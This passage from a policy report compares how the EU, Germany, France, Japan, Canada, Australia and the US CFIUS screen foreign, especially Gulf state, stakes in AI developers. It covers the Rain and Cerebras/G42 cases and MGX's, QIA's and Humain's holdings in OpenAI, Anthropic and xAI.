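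Without the seat, the 3 percent stake is outside CFIUS's reach and very probably outside the UK's as well. The British government has acted on stakes below 25 percent, but those were larger than 3 percent. It made final orders on Bharti Televentures' purchase of 24.5 percent of the telecoms company BT and on MIC UAE Investments 2's purchase of 12.93 percent of Paragraf, a graphene electronics company. Another order concerned the rights that Emirates Telecommunications Group, which the UAE's government controls, received under a written "strategic relationship agreement" with Vodafone. A fund with 3 percent, no such agreement and a lot of money to invest in the next round would be a much harder case under British law, even though its influence on the company might be greater.

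## How the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia screen stakes in AI companies

Canada's government could review a 3 percent stake that carried no votes or other rights, which CFIUS could not do and British ministers very probably could not. In Japan, a state fund might need clearance before buying even one share in an unlisted developer. In the European Union, the rules vary by country, but a new regulation will require every member state to screen some AI investments.

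### The EU's new regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) replaces a 2019 law that helped member states share information about foreign investments but left some of them without a screening system. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the regulation on 8 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. The regulation does not cover deals completed by then, so a fund that buys into a European developer in 2027 will face only the older rules.

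From 2028, every member state must require investors to get authorization before they complete certain deals, including investments in companies that research or develop advanced AI. The regulation limits this to technology for two groups of models and the systems based on them:

- general-purpose models with "systemic risk"
- general-purpose models suitable for developing space or defense applications

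The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the former American entry for model weights. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would reach the EU threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens.

The defense category is ambiguous. The words about space and defense could describe only the systems built on a model, in which case the regulation would cover every general-purpose model. That would make the separate category for systemic risk pointless, so the words probably limit the models too. This limit may not exclude many models, since a capable language model can help engineers with many kinds of military software. Investors in a start-up that builds its product on another company's largest model may also have to file, because the regulation covers systems based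 on such models. The British government plans to exclude licensed AI of this kind.

The regulation has no percentage threshold. It applies to investments that create a lasting link with the company and enable "effective participation in the management or control" of it. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, an investor may have such participation if it can materially affect the company's decisions through votes, contracts, board seats or "leverage resulting from supplier relationships". A Gulf fund that owned shares in a developer and also rented data centers to it might qualify. The recitals exclude purely financial purchases by investors who don't intend to influence the company.

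They treat informal influence more broadly once the regulation covers an investment. Officials should then ask whether a foreign government could work through the investor, including by "applying personal or political pressure". This describes much of what worried Amodei. It can justify restricting a covered investment, but it doesn't bring a passive investment within the regulation.

In the EU, the country where the company is established makes the final decision, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If a foreign government controls the investor, the host country must tell the other members and the European Commission within 15 days of the filing. They can comment or give an opinion, and the host country must give this "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it can approve a deal even if all the others oppose it.

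### Germany, France and the case of Mistral

Germany added AI to its list of sensitive sectors in 2021, according to the German law firm POELLATH (2021). The entry covers companies whose AI products can improve their own algorithms and can be used for purposes such as automated cyberattacks, impersonating people to spread disinformation, or surveillance. Because the test depends on what a product can do, a general-purpose developer would find it harder to avoid than the British definition, which refers to the purposes of a company's work.

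An investor from outside the EU must notify Germany's economy ministry before acquiring 20 percent of the votes in such a company. Below that, the ministry can open a review on its own initiative if the investor gains comparable influence by other means, such as a veto over strategic decisions. A fund with 3 percent and no such rights is outside both rules. If a fund already has 20 percent, the ministry can review further purchases that take it to 25, 40, 50 or 75 percent, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz. The fund could therefore invest billions more in later rounds without a new review if its share of the votes stayed below the next threshold.

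The ministry consults the foreign, defense and interior ministries. Dechert reports that the ministry still scrutinizes state-owned investors from the Middle East but does not always block them. The German government is preparing a separate investment screening law to carry out the EU regulation.

In France, the economy minister decides on foreign investments in sensitive activities, which include AI research and development. Investors from outside the EU need authorization to acquire 25 percent of the votes in an unlisted company, or 10 percent in a listed one. Investors from inside the EU need it only if they acquire control. The *Foreign Investment Screening System Annual Report* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Finance compares the G7 countries and indicates that France can order a sale only if the investment required authorization. France has no equivalent of Germany's power to review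 smaller stakes.

Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, based in Paris, shows how much these rules leave out. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that print advanced chips, announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral. It received about 11 percent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, which advises management. Mistral's other foreign shareholders include Nvidia and American venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst.

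ASML did not need French authorization for its stake in Mistral, because it is an EU company and did not acquire control. Mistral's American investors would have needed it only if they had reached 25 percent of the votes or gained control. The French government publishes annual totals instead of individual decisions, so the public cannot tell from them whether officials examined a particular investor.

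A Gulf fund that bought the same stake as ASML on the same terms would also have been below the French threshold. After January 2028, the committee seat and the size of the stake might amount to "effective participation" under the EU regulation. However, the regulation's recitals allow member states to set their own voting thresholds, and it is unclear whether France could keep one that exempted an investor with that much influence.

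### Japan

Most AI developers probably belong to a sector on Japan's list of sensitive sectors. The list does not name AI, but it includes software and information processing services, which the government added in 2019 because of cybersecurity. Some would also be in the narrower group of "core" sectors, where the government sees the greatest risk. These include dual-use technologies, cybersecurity services and programs designed for critical infrastructure.

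A foreign investor must notify the government before acquiring 1 percent of a listed company in any of these sectors. The ministry explains that shareholders with 1 percent of the votes can submit proposals to a Japanese company's shareholder meeting. The rules count shares and votes separately, so an investor cannot avoid them by giving up its votes. For an unlisted company, the investor must notify the government before acquiring even one share.

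Many passive investors are exempt. To qualify, an investor must promise that neither it nor anyone closely related to it will join the board, that it will not propose selling or closing the sensitive business, and that it will not access nonpublic information about the company's technology. For listed companies in core sectors, ordinary investors must also stay out of important committees, make no written proposals that demand a reply by a deadline, and hold less than 10 percent, though foreign financial institutions can hold more. Investors in unlisted companies in core sectors are never exempt.

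State-owned investors cannot use the exemption unless the Japanese government has accredited them. An unaccredited Gulf sovereign wealth fund would have to notify the government before buying even one share of an unlisted developer in any listed sector. An accredited fund could buy without notifying if the developer was outside the core sectors and the fund kept the commitments the exemption requires. In 2025 Japan also excluded investors if foreign law or a contract obliges them to help another government collect information related to Japan's security.

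Japan's finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry make the decision. Since June 2026 the Japan Foreign Investment Committee has helped them by bringing in foreign affairs, defense and national security officials. Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026) notes that the two ministers keep the formal power.

Japan received 3,401 filings in the year to March 2026, far more than the 392 France received in 2024, even though the French figure includes inquiries about whether a deal needed authorization. The Japanese government plans to narrow the listed information technology sector to activities that matter for security, which could remove some AI developers from the list. But an amendment that takes effect by June 2027 will let officials demand reports from high-risk investors in unlisted sectors, including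 unaccredited state investors, and order them to sell their shares if necessary.

### Canada and Australia

Canada can review a much wider range of foreign investments than investors must report. According to the law firm BLG, the Investment Canada Act lets the cabinet block, unwind or attach conditions to any foreign investment it considers harmful to national security, including a minority stake without control. Davies' *Investment Canada Act* confirms that this power applies to investments of any value. The government's security guidelines list AI as a sensitive technology and provide for closer scrutiny of state-owned investors.

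At present, investors generally have to file only when they acquire control of a Canadian business, and many can file up to 30 days after closing. If an investor with a small stake does not file voluntarily, the government has five years to start a review. It began extended reviews of 30 investments in 2024-25.

Canada's Parliament passed amendments in 2024 to give officials earlier warning, but only some are in force. Since 3 September 2024, the industry minister can impose temporary conditions during a review and accept binding promises from the investor (Fasken, *Investment Canada Act*, 2026). A temporary condition could bar an investor from accessing a developer's model weights until the review ended.

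Canada's duty to file before closing in sensitive sectors was still not in force in July 2026, according to Blakes' *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026). It will cover some minority stakes, depending on whether the investor gets rights such as access to nonpublic technical information. A fund without such rights would still have nothing to file, although the cabinet could review its investment. The law firm Cassels expected the government to publish draft regulations in the fall and bring them into force in early 2027. Those regulations will define the sectors, so it is not yet certain that AI will be included.

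Under Australia's Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, a foreign investor needs the Treasurer's approval to buy a "direct interest" in a "national security business". The definition of such a business does not name AI, but it would cover a developer that supplied critical technology for military or intelligence use, operated certain critical infrastructure, or stored classified information. A direct interest is usually a stake of 10 percent, but it can be 5 percent if the investor and the company have a business agreement, or any percentage that lets the investor influence the company's management or policy.

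State investors need approval to take a direct interest in any Australian business, regardless of its sector or value. The government generally treats an investor as a state investor if a foreign government holds at least 20 percent of it, compared with 49 percent in the American filing test. A direct interest usually starts at 10 percent, but a fund that also had a data center contract with an AI developer might need approval at 5 percent. The Treasurer can also call in some other investments for review up to ten years after they are made if they raise security concerns.

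| | Is AI a named sector? | What stake requires a filing? | Can officials review a smaller stake? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, from January 2028 | Yes, for advanced general-purpose AI | One that allows effective participation in management or control | Not if it is purely financial | The member state |
| Germany | Yes, for listed capabilities | 20 percent of votes | Yes, if other rights bring comparable influence | Economy ministry |
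| France | Yes, for research and development | Control, or for non-EU investors 25 percent of votes (10 percent if listed) | No | Economy minister |
| Canada | In security guidelines; filing sectors not yet set | Control | Yes, any stake | Cabinet |
| Japan | No, but software and information services are covered | One share if unlisted, 1 percent if listed, unless exempt | Only in limited cases | Finance minister and the industry's minister |
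| Australia | No, but some military and intelligence technology is covered | Usually 10 percent, or less with a business agreement or influence | Only in limited cases | Treasurer |

### When several governments review one deal

A large developer may have a parent company in California, research laboratories in Paris and Munich, and offices in Toronto and Tokyo. Each government applies its own law to an investment in the parent. Germany can screen indirect stakes in German companies, according to the economy ministry's (BMWK) guidance, *Scope of application of the investment screening procedure*. Japan's 2026 amendment covers investors who buy foreign companies with Japanese holdings, but it is expected to apply only to stakes of at least 50 percent of the foreign company's votes, according to Orrick's *Japan Passes Major Reform of Foreign Investment Screening Regime Under FEFTA* (2026).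 A company can fall under Canada's security rules just by having staff or assets in the country.

If a Gulf fund bought 12 percent of this parent and got a board seat, its stake would be below the percentage thresholds in Germany, France and Japan. CFIUS could review the deal if the parent was a TID US business, and Canada could probably review it too, but neither could rely on a European or Japanese filing to learn of the deal.

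When more than one EU country screens a deal, the investor should file in all of them on the same day under the regulation. The governments must then coordinate their timing and discuss whether their decisions are compatible, but each makes its own decision. A country's conditions may protect only part of the company. France could forbid the Paris laboratory to share its research with the fund, but the fund might get the same information from the parent in California unless the parent also agreed to the restriction.

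Governments can reduce such gaps by sharing information. American law allows CFIUS to give confidential information to allied governments when national security requires it. Canada's 2024 amendments widened the minister's power to share information with foreign counterparts, and Japan's law has a similar provision. The EU regulation allows the Commission and member states to cooperate with other countries, but they can generally use information received under the regulation only for the purpose it was provided for.

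Sharing information would be most useful where an investor's rights are hidden in private contracts. If a fund told Canadian officials about an observer seat but did not file in the United States, Canada could give CFIUS the evidence it needed to start an inquiry. These provisions allow governments to share information but do not require it, and a government that never received a filing may have nothing to share.

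### Which rules reach an investor without votes

Canada has the broadest power over state funds that invest in AI developers, but Japan's rules come closest to catching these investments in practice. In Japan, an unaccredited state fund must notify the government before it buys any shares in a privately held developer in a designated sector, so officials do not have to discover the deal or prove that the fund has influence.

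Japan can also act against passive investors after they buy. An investor that uses the exemption must keep its promises for as long as it holds the shares. If it later accepted a private briefing on how the developer trains its models, the government could order it to comply and eventually to sell its shares.

The filing duty also partly addresses Amodei's worry about future funding rounds. A state fund that cannot use the exemption must notify again when it buys more shares in an unlisted developer, even if it gains no new rights. Japan also treats some loans of more than a year as investments that need prior notification. Japanese officials could therefore see a developer becoming more dependent on one foreign state. They would still have to judge whether that dependence threatened national security. A fund could also put pressure on the company between rounds without buying or lending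 anything.

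## What CFIUS has done in AI cases

The two best-known CFIUS cases involving Gulf investment in AI companies both concern chip makers. A fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company reportedly had to sell its shares in the start-up Rain Neuromorphics, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 gave up voting rights on shares it had agreed to buy in Cerebras. Neither case shows how the committee would treat a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 names no AI company, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the committee has reviewed such a stake.

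### Rain Neuromorphics

Rain, also called Rain AI, designs brain-inspired chips meant to use less power. In 2022, Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture capital fund owned by Saudi Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain's $25 million funding round. Prosperity7 later sold its shares. CFIUS had reviewed the investment and told the fund to unwind it, according to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023).

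PitchBook, which collects data on private investments, recorded that Prosperity7 sold its stake to the Silicon Valley firm Grep VC. The evidence that CFIUS forced the sale is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg News. Rain, both funds, and Sam Altman, who is OpenAI's chief executive and was an early investor in Rain, did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. CFIUS would not comment on individual deals.

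If the account is right, Prosperity7 sold without an order from the President, since CFIUS reports no presidential decisions for 2021, 2022 or 2023. The fund may have signed an agreement to sell or expected an order if it refused. It is not publicly known whether the parties had filed, what rights the shares carried, or what risk the committee saw. Bloomberg noted American worries about Gulf investors' ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars in the energy sector, but did not report that CFIUS gave those worries as its reason.

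The case suggests that a small deal can attract the committee's attention. Rain's technology was at an early stage, and the whole funding round was less than 0.1% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026.

### Cerebras and G42

The Cerebras case is better documented because the company wanted to go public and had to disclose its risks to potential investors. Cerebras, based in California, makes an AI chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. G42 bought about 1 percent of the company for $40 million in 2021, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*.

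G42 was far more important as a customer. Cerebras's *Risk Factors* (2024), part of its first filing for a stock market listing, reports that G42 provided 83 percent of the company's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. G42 had also agreed to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025. That purchase would have given it more than 5 percent of Cerebras, according to a Reuters story carried by XM, *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay on G42*.

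The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS that G42 would buy voting shares. They then changed the agreement to make the new shares non-voting, and asked in September 2024 to withdraw the notice. NBC Miami, drawing on the company's prospectus, reports that they thought CFIUS had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares. Paramount later made much the same argument about its Gulf investors.

Changing the shares did not end the case, because parties need CFIUS's approval to withdraw a notice it has accepted. In October 2024 Reuters' sources expected Cerebras to postpone its listing. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reports that the committee was still considering the withdrawal request the following March, and that an unfilled Treasury post was slowing the decision. G42 once had close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. CP24's *Cerebras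 IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) recounts that G42 cut those ties and signed a national security agreement with the US government in 2024 so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it.

On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). News outlets described this as clearance, but the statement could also mean that CFIUS had let the parties withdraw their filing. The difference matters to AI developers that want to sell non-voting shares to a state fund. If CFIUS cleared the deal, it had decided it had jurisdiction. If it approved a withdrawal because the shares carried no votes, the case supports Paramount. CFIUS could also have set conditions that neither side disclosed.

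Cerebras did not list its shares that spring. In October 2025 it withdrew its filing, days after raising $1.1 billion privately. It was unclear whether the two events were connected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). By December the company no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). Cerebras filed again in April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). In May it sold 30 million shares to the public at $185 each (Cerebras, 2026).

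The sale came almost 20 months after the first filing, but the unresolved CFIUS case directly explains only the first six months. Concern about G42 may have outlasted the case, since Semafor cites a Reuters report that the company's ties to G42 had delayed its plans.

Cerebras still has a class of non-voting shares, each convertible into one ordinary voting share. A later filing by Cerebras (2026) lists 3,682,000 of them outstanding in June 2026, about 1.6 percent of all the company's shares, but does not identify the holders. Converting all of them would give the holders just over 0.1 percent of the votes, because another class carries 20 votes per share. A small investor in a company with this structure therefore loses very little by giving up its votes.

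Cerebras also remained dependent on the UAE after the review. G42's share of its revenue fell to 24 percent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi provided another 62 percent, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Together the two customers, which the *Teardown* describes as related entities, accounted for 86 percent of revenue, or about $440 million of $510 million. Customers in the UAE could still have hurt Cerebras badly by taking their business elsewhere, whatever CFIUS did about the shares.

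The protections that Cerebras has made public come from export law. In 2024 it told investors that all the systems G42 had bought were, or would be, installed in the United States, where they needed no export license. By 2026 Cerebras had licenses to ship systems to G42 and the university in the UAE. The licenses require both the company and its customers to meet "rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion and abuse of the technology. This somewhat supports those who would rather regulate technology directly than review shareholdings, although CFIUS may also have obtained promises in private.

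### What carries over to model developers

CFIUS probably has firmer jurisdiction over investors in a maker of advanced AI chips than over investors in an AI developer. The government controls exports of such chips, so their designs are more likely to count as critical technologies. If so, CFIUS could review a small non-voting stake that came with a briefing on how the chips work. It might not be able to review the same stake in an AI developer, with a similar briefing on its models, now that model weights are no longer on the export control list.

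A forced sale also protects a chip maker better than it protects a model developer, because anyone who obtained Cerebras's designs would still need a factory able to produce the chips, while a model's weights can be run on computers that are already on sale. Cerebras itself relies on a manufacturer in Taiwan.

The lesson about leverage applies more directly to large AI developers. G42 gave up voting rights but kept leverage because Cerebras depended heavily on its business. Large developers have many more customers, so a state fund's leverage over them is more likely to come from the next funding round. CFIUS has no general power to review either a sales contract or an investment that nobody has yet proposed.

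The case also gives developers a reason not to file. Once Cerebras and G42 had notified CFIUS, they needed its permission to withdraw the notice, and resolving the matter took about six months. If they had agreed on non-voting shares from the start and never filed, they might have avoided the wait, but CFIUS could later have opened a review itself. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to remove rights from a stake before contacting the committee. That would reduce the investor's formal access, but officials would never see the contract.

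### The committee's figures for 2025

CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations across all industries in 2025. It has no category for AI. It classifies American companies by standard industry codes, so a model developer might appear among the 20 notices for software publishers, the 20 for computer systems design or the 12 for scientific research. Chip makers belong to a group with 17 notices, up from four the year before.

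CFIUS adopted conditions or other protective measures for 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total. In 15 of these cases it cleared the deal under a mitigation agreement. The rest include two presidential orders prohibiting a purchase and temporary measures that applied during a review or while the parties abandoned a deal. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the risk, or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. Parties dropped three other deals for commercial reasons.

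These percentages understate how often the committee intervenes, because they count refiled notices separately. Parties refiled 37 within the year, so the 207 notices represent roughly 170 deals. CFIUS cleared 15 of these with agreements, seven fell through over security concerns, and the President prohibited two, a total of 24, or about one in seven. This estimate excludes the outcomes of another 14 notices that parties refiled in 2026. Most withdrawals came after the committee had told the parties that their deal posed a security risk.

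At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions. Officials made 40 site visits during the year, about one for every six agreements or sets of conditions. On these visits they interview managers and staff, inspect records and test who can get into buildings and computer systems. They also receive reports from companies and use outside auditors, so a company that was not visited may still have had some supervision.

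CFIUS requested nine filings after its 62 inquiries into unfiled deals. Parties to two other deals filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. In 2023 the committee opened 60 inquiries and requested 13 filings, according to the lawyers McBride and Dibble. The small number of requests could mean that most unfiled deals are harmless or outside the committee's jurisdiction. It could also mean that officials lacked the evidence to go further.

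CFIUS can take years to find a deal that the companies did not file with it. It first identified Suirui's 2020 purchase of Jupiter Systems for review in March 2024, according to Regulatory & Compliance's *Unsheathing Its Sword* (2026), and President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter 16 months later. In *Jupiter's Chinese Orbit*, the law firm Freshfields suspects that the two companies limited publicity to avoid scrutiny, though the facts of the case are not public. The government's lawsuit against Suirui was its first to enforce a CFIUS order.

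### Comparing the Gulf states with China

Chinese investors filed more notices than Emirati investors between 2023 and 2025, and far more than Saudi or Qatari investors. The table excludes real estate notices and counts Hong Kong under China.

| Investor's home | Notices, 2023-2025 | Declarations, 2023-2025 | Filings about critical technology companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 61 | 15 | 8 |
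| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Qatar | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 87 | 9 | 8 |

CFIUS does not publish outcomes by country, so the table does not show that the committee is stricter with Emirati investors than with Qatari ones. The table would be the same if it had cleared all 61 Emirati notices without conditions and made the parties abandon all five Qatari deals.

The number of notices also depends on how much a country invests and, because most filings are voluntary, on how cautious its investors are. An Emirati fund that buys many American companies and wants protection from a later review will file often, while a fund that takes only non-voting stakes may never file. Investors who expect an easy review can submit a short declaration instead of a notice, which lowers their count.

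Refiling distorts the comparison further. China had the most notices in 2025, with 33, but Japan, the UAE and Canada ranked highest when CFIUS counted each deal only once. Canada had only 15 notices that year, and China had no more deals than Canada, so China's 33 notices apparently came from at most 15 deals. Chinese investors seem to have refiled unusually often, which suggests that their reviews were difficult. This refiling is better evidence of strictness than the total number of notices, but it could reflect a few very difficult cases.

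CFIUS also studies investment from countries that boycott Israel, which include Saudi Arabia and Qatar but not the UAE. It found 13 such acquisitions in 2025, worth at least $58.5 billion, and either reviewed each one or checked it under its procedures for unfiled deals. The study leaves out stakes below 50 percent that appear only in the commercial database it uses, so it would probably miss a Qatari fund's unfiled minority stake in an AI developer.

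### How secrecy distorts the picture

The public cases are not a fair sample of what CFIUS does. Reporters have more reason to write about a forced sale than about a routine clearance, and sources have more reason to leak it. Someone who knew only about Rain might think that the committee regularly expels Gulf investors from AI companies. CFIUS cannot correct that impression by describing the investments it cleared, because it must keep them confidential.

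Secrecy can also make the committee look weaker than it is. An investor may drop a plan on its lawyers' advice, or give up a board seat before signing to avoid having to file. Neither appears in the statistics. If CFIUS imposes strict conditions, the company may announce only that it has completed the deal.

Suppose 20 foreign funds want stakes in American AI companies. Six give up after talking to their lawyers. Eight drop their request for an observer seat and buy shares without filing. Five file and are cleared without conditions. CFIUS makes the last one sell its stake, and the press reports the sale. Review would have changed the plans of 15 of the 20 funds, but the public would know of only 14 investments, 13 of which survived, and might conclude that review hardly matters. If the six had dropped out because the price was too high, and the eight had never wanted a seat, review would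 have changed only one fund's plans.

### What disclosure would help

The most useful information would be the rights each investor first sought and the rights it received. CFIUS already has much of this for the deals it reviews, because parties describe their terms when they file and report any changes. It could publish how many investors in AI companies lost votes, board seats or technical access during a review. G42 would count as one that gave up votes. Officials would have to interpret these figures carefully, because an investor that expects to bargain may ask for rights it does not need.

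CFIUS could also publish outcomes by type of investor and technology, with a separate category for model developers. Some groups are so small that this might reveal individual deals. There were only five Qatari notices in three years, for example, so the committee would need to combine figures for several Gulf states or several years. It could report how long after closing it found deals that had not been filed. Congress could let the committee release summaries of cases once the technology was out of date. The UK already names the parties when it announces a final order.

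Companies can disclose their own filings without a change in the law, because the duty of confidentiality binds the committee rather than the companies. Cerebras disclosed its filing, and an AI developer could disclose both its filing and any conditions it accepted.

None of this would capture investors who changed their plans before contacting CFIUS. To estimate that effect, researchers could compare the terms investors received in the same funding round. If American funds got observer seats and technical briefings while a Gulf fund that invested as much got neither, the prospect of review might be the reason. But the company might have refused the fund those rights on its own initiative, so researchers would need to see early drafts of the agreement as well as the final one.

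## What Gulf investors hold in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and the Saudi company Humain has invested in xAI. The rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026. None of these investors can outvote the people who control the three developers, and there is no well-documented case of a developer changing a decision because one of these investors asked. But outsiders know little about the terms of the investments, so they might not hear of such a case.

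### The 2026 funding rounds

MGX took part in all four of the large rounds that the three developers announced between January and May 2026.

| Round | MGX's role | Other Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, $20 billion, January | Participant | Qatar Investment Authority, Humain |
| Anthropic, $30 billion, February | Co-lead | Qatar Investment Authority |
| OpenAI, $122 billion, March | Co-lead | None confirmed |
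| Anthropic, $65 billion, May | Participant | Qatar Investment Authority |

A lead investor usually commits a large sum and helps negotiate the price, but the title carries no fixed rights. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX already owned part of Anthropic when it co-led the February round. The March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI.

MGX was less prominent in Anthropic's May round. Anthropic named six co-leads, none of them from the Gulf, and listed MGX among 18 other significant investors. The Qatari fund was not on that list, though Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that it invested again. It may have put in less than the investors Anthropic listed.

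Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced in February that it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. The merger converted Humain's stake into SpaceX shares. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, invested in xAI in 2024.

The stakes are harder to measure than the rounds, but MGX's gain on Anthropic implies a minimum size for its holding. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News the holding had gained about $20 billion on paper at the closing price of $97.17 on Anthropic's first day of trading. A holding cannot have gained more than it is worth, so MGX must own at least 206 million shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6 percent, which implies that Anthropic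 had about 13.3 billion shares outstanding. MGX therefore owns at least 1.5 percent of the company.

The actual size of MGX's stake depends on what it paid. If its average price was half the closing price, the stake was worth $40 billion, or about 3 percent of the company. Either way, MGX is among the larger financial investors. Menlo and Lightspeed, two American venture capital firms that backed Anthropic, each held a stake worth about $25 billion after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

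### The sale of FTX's shares

Abu Dhabi money went into Anthropic before any of these rounds, through the sale of FTX's stake. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had invested in Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. In 2024 its administrators sold the stake, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8 percent, for a reported $884 million. That price would value Anthropic at only about $11 billion, so it probably covers just the larger of two sales.

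Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, reportedly bought a large part of the shares. Mubadala is also a founding partner of MGX, together with G42.

Anthropic was in effect conducting its own investment review. It accepted one Gulf monarchy as an investor and refused another, without a government having to block either. Anthropic lost little money by refusing, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so the refusal is weak evidence that the company would turn down a state fund when it needed the money itself.

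### Who controls the three companies

Anthropic has seven directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four and shareholders elect three by general vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they decide who fills those three seats.

MGX has some votes at Anthropic, but they have little practical value. It bought more stock in the public offering, where Anthropic sold only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. An investor with 3 percent of the Class A shares has about 1.5 percent of the general vote, and the founders win however it votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

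There are two exceptions. If a majority of the seven founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so the Class A holders decide the matter. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The 3 percent investor would then have 3 percent of the general vote, but the trust would still elect most of the board.

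To influence that majority, a state would have to influence the trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The four in office when the company went public included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, as Mowshowitz points out, but none of these routes gives an outside investor a decisive say.

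The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can replace them. It held about 26 percent of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, but its power over the board comes from special governance rights rather than the size of its stake. MGX could therefore put more money into OpenAI in every round without gaining the power to choose a director.

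Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and with it xAI. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the public offering, Musk owned 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). These figures imply that all the Class A shares together had about a tenth of the votes, so an investor with 1 percent of Class A would have had about 0.1 percent. *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (Wang, 2026) reports that Musk was also due to remain chief executive and to chair the nine-member board.

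Concentrated control protects a company from hostile votes but not from persuasion. An investor that wants a favor from SpaceX needs to convince one man, who also runs other companies that may want the investor's money. At Anthropic, it would have to convince several founders and perhaps the trustees. OpenAI's management might have to explain a major decision to directors whom the Foundation can dismiss.

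The merger also changed how American law treats xAI's investors. SpaceX is a TID US business, whatever the status of xAI's models, because its rockets and satellites contain export-controlled technology. A Gulf fund that received an observer seat at SpaceX would fall under CFIUS review and would probably have to file, but if it received only a briefing on how xAI trains its models, it might still be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

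### What would count as influence

Four kinds of decision would be evidence that a Gulf investor had influenced a developer:

- **Changed policy:** the company drops or softens a rule about customers, safety or release after the investor objects to it.
- **Site choice:** it builds a data center in the investor's country although it had a better site elsewhere.
- **Market access:** it offers the investor's government a model, or terms, that it refuses to comparable customers.
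- **Silence:** it avoids criticizing the investor's government on a subject where it criticizes others.

In each of these cases, showing that an investor influenced the company requires both a decision that pleases the investor and some reason to think the company would otherwise have acted differently.

In the best-documented change of policy, Anthropic went from refusing Saudi capital in 2024 to seeking Emirati and Qatari capital in 2025. In a message to staff, Amodei connected the change to the cost of staying at the frontier. This is good evidence that the need for capital can lead a developer to change its rules. But the investors do not appear to have demanded anything. Anthropic changed its position to attract them, before receiving the money it sought.

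OpenAI and xAI have both planned data centers in the Gulf. OpenAI announced one in Abu Dhabi with G42 in May 2025, when MGX was already a shareholder. In November 2025, xAI and Humain announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, three months before Humain disclosed its investment in xAI. These are the most suggestive cases of investor influence, because the investors or their partners gained something concrete. However, the Gulf also offers cheap energy and governments willing to pay for construction, which could attract a developer with no shareholders there. Because the xAI site was announced before the investment was disclosed, the site may have attracted the investment, or the two sides may have negotiated them together.

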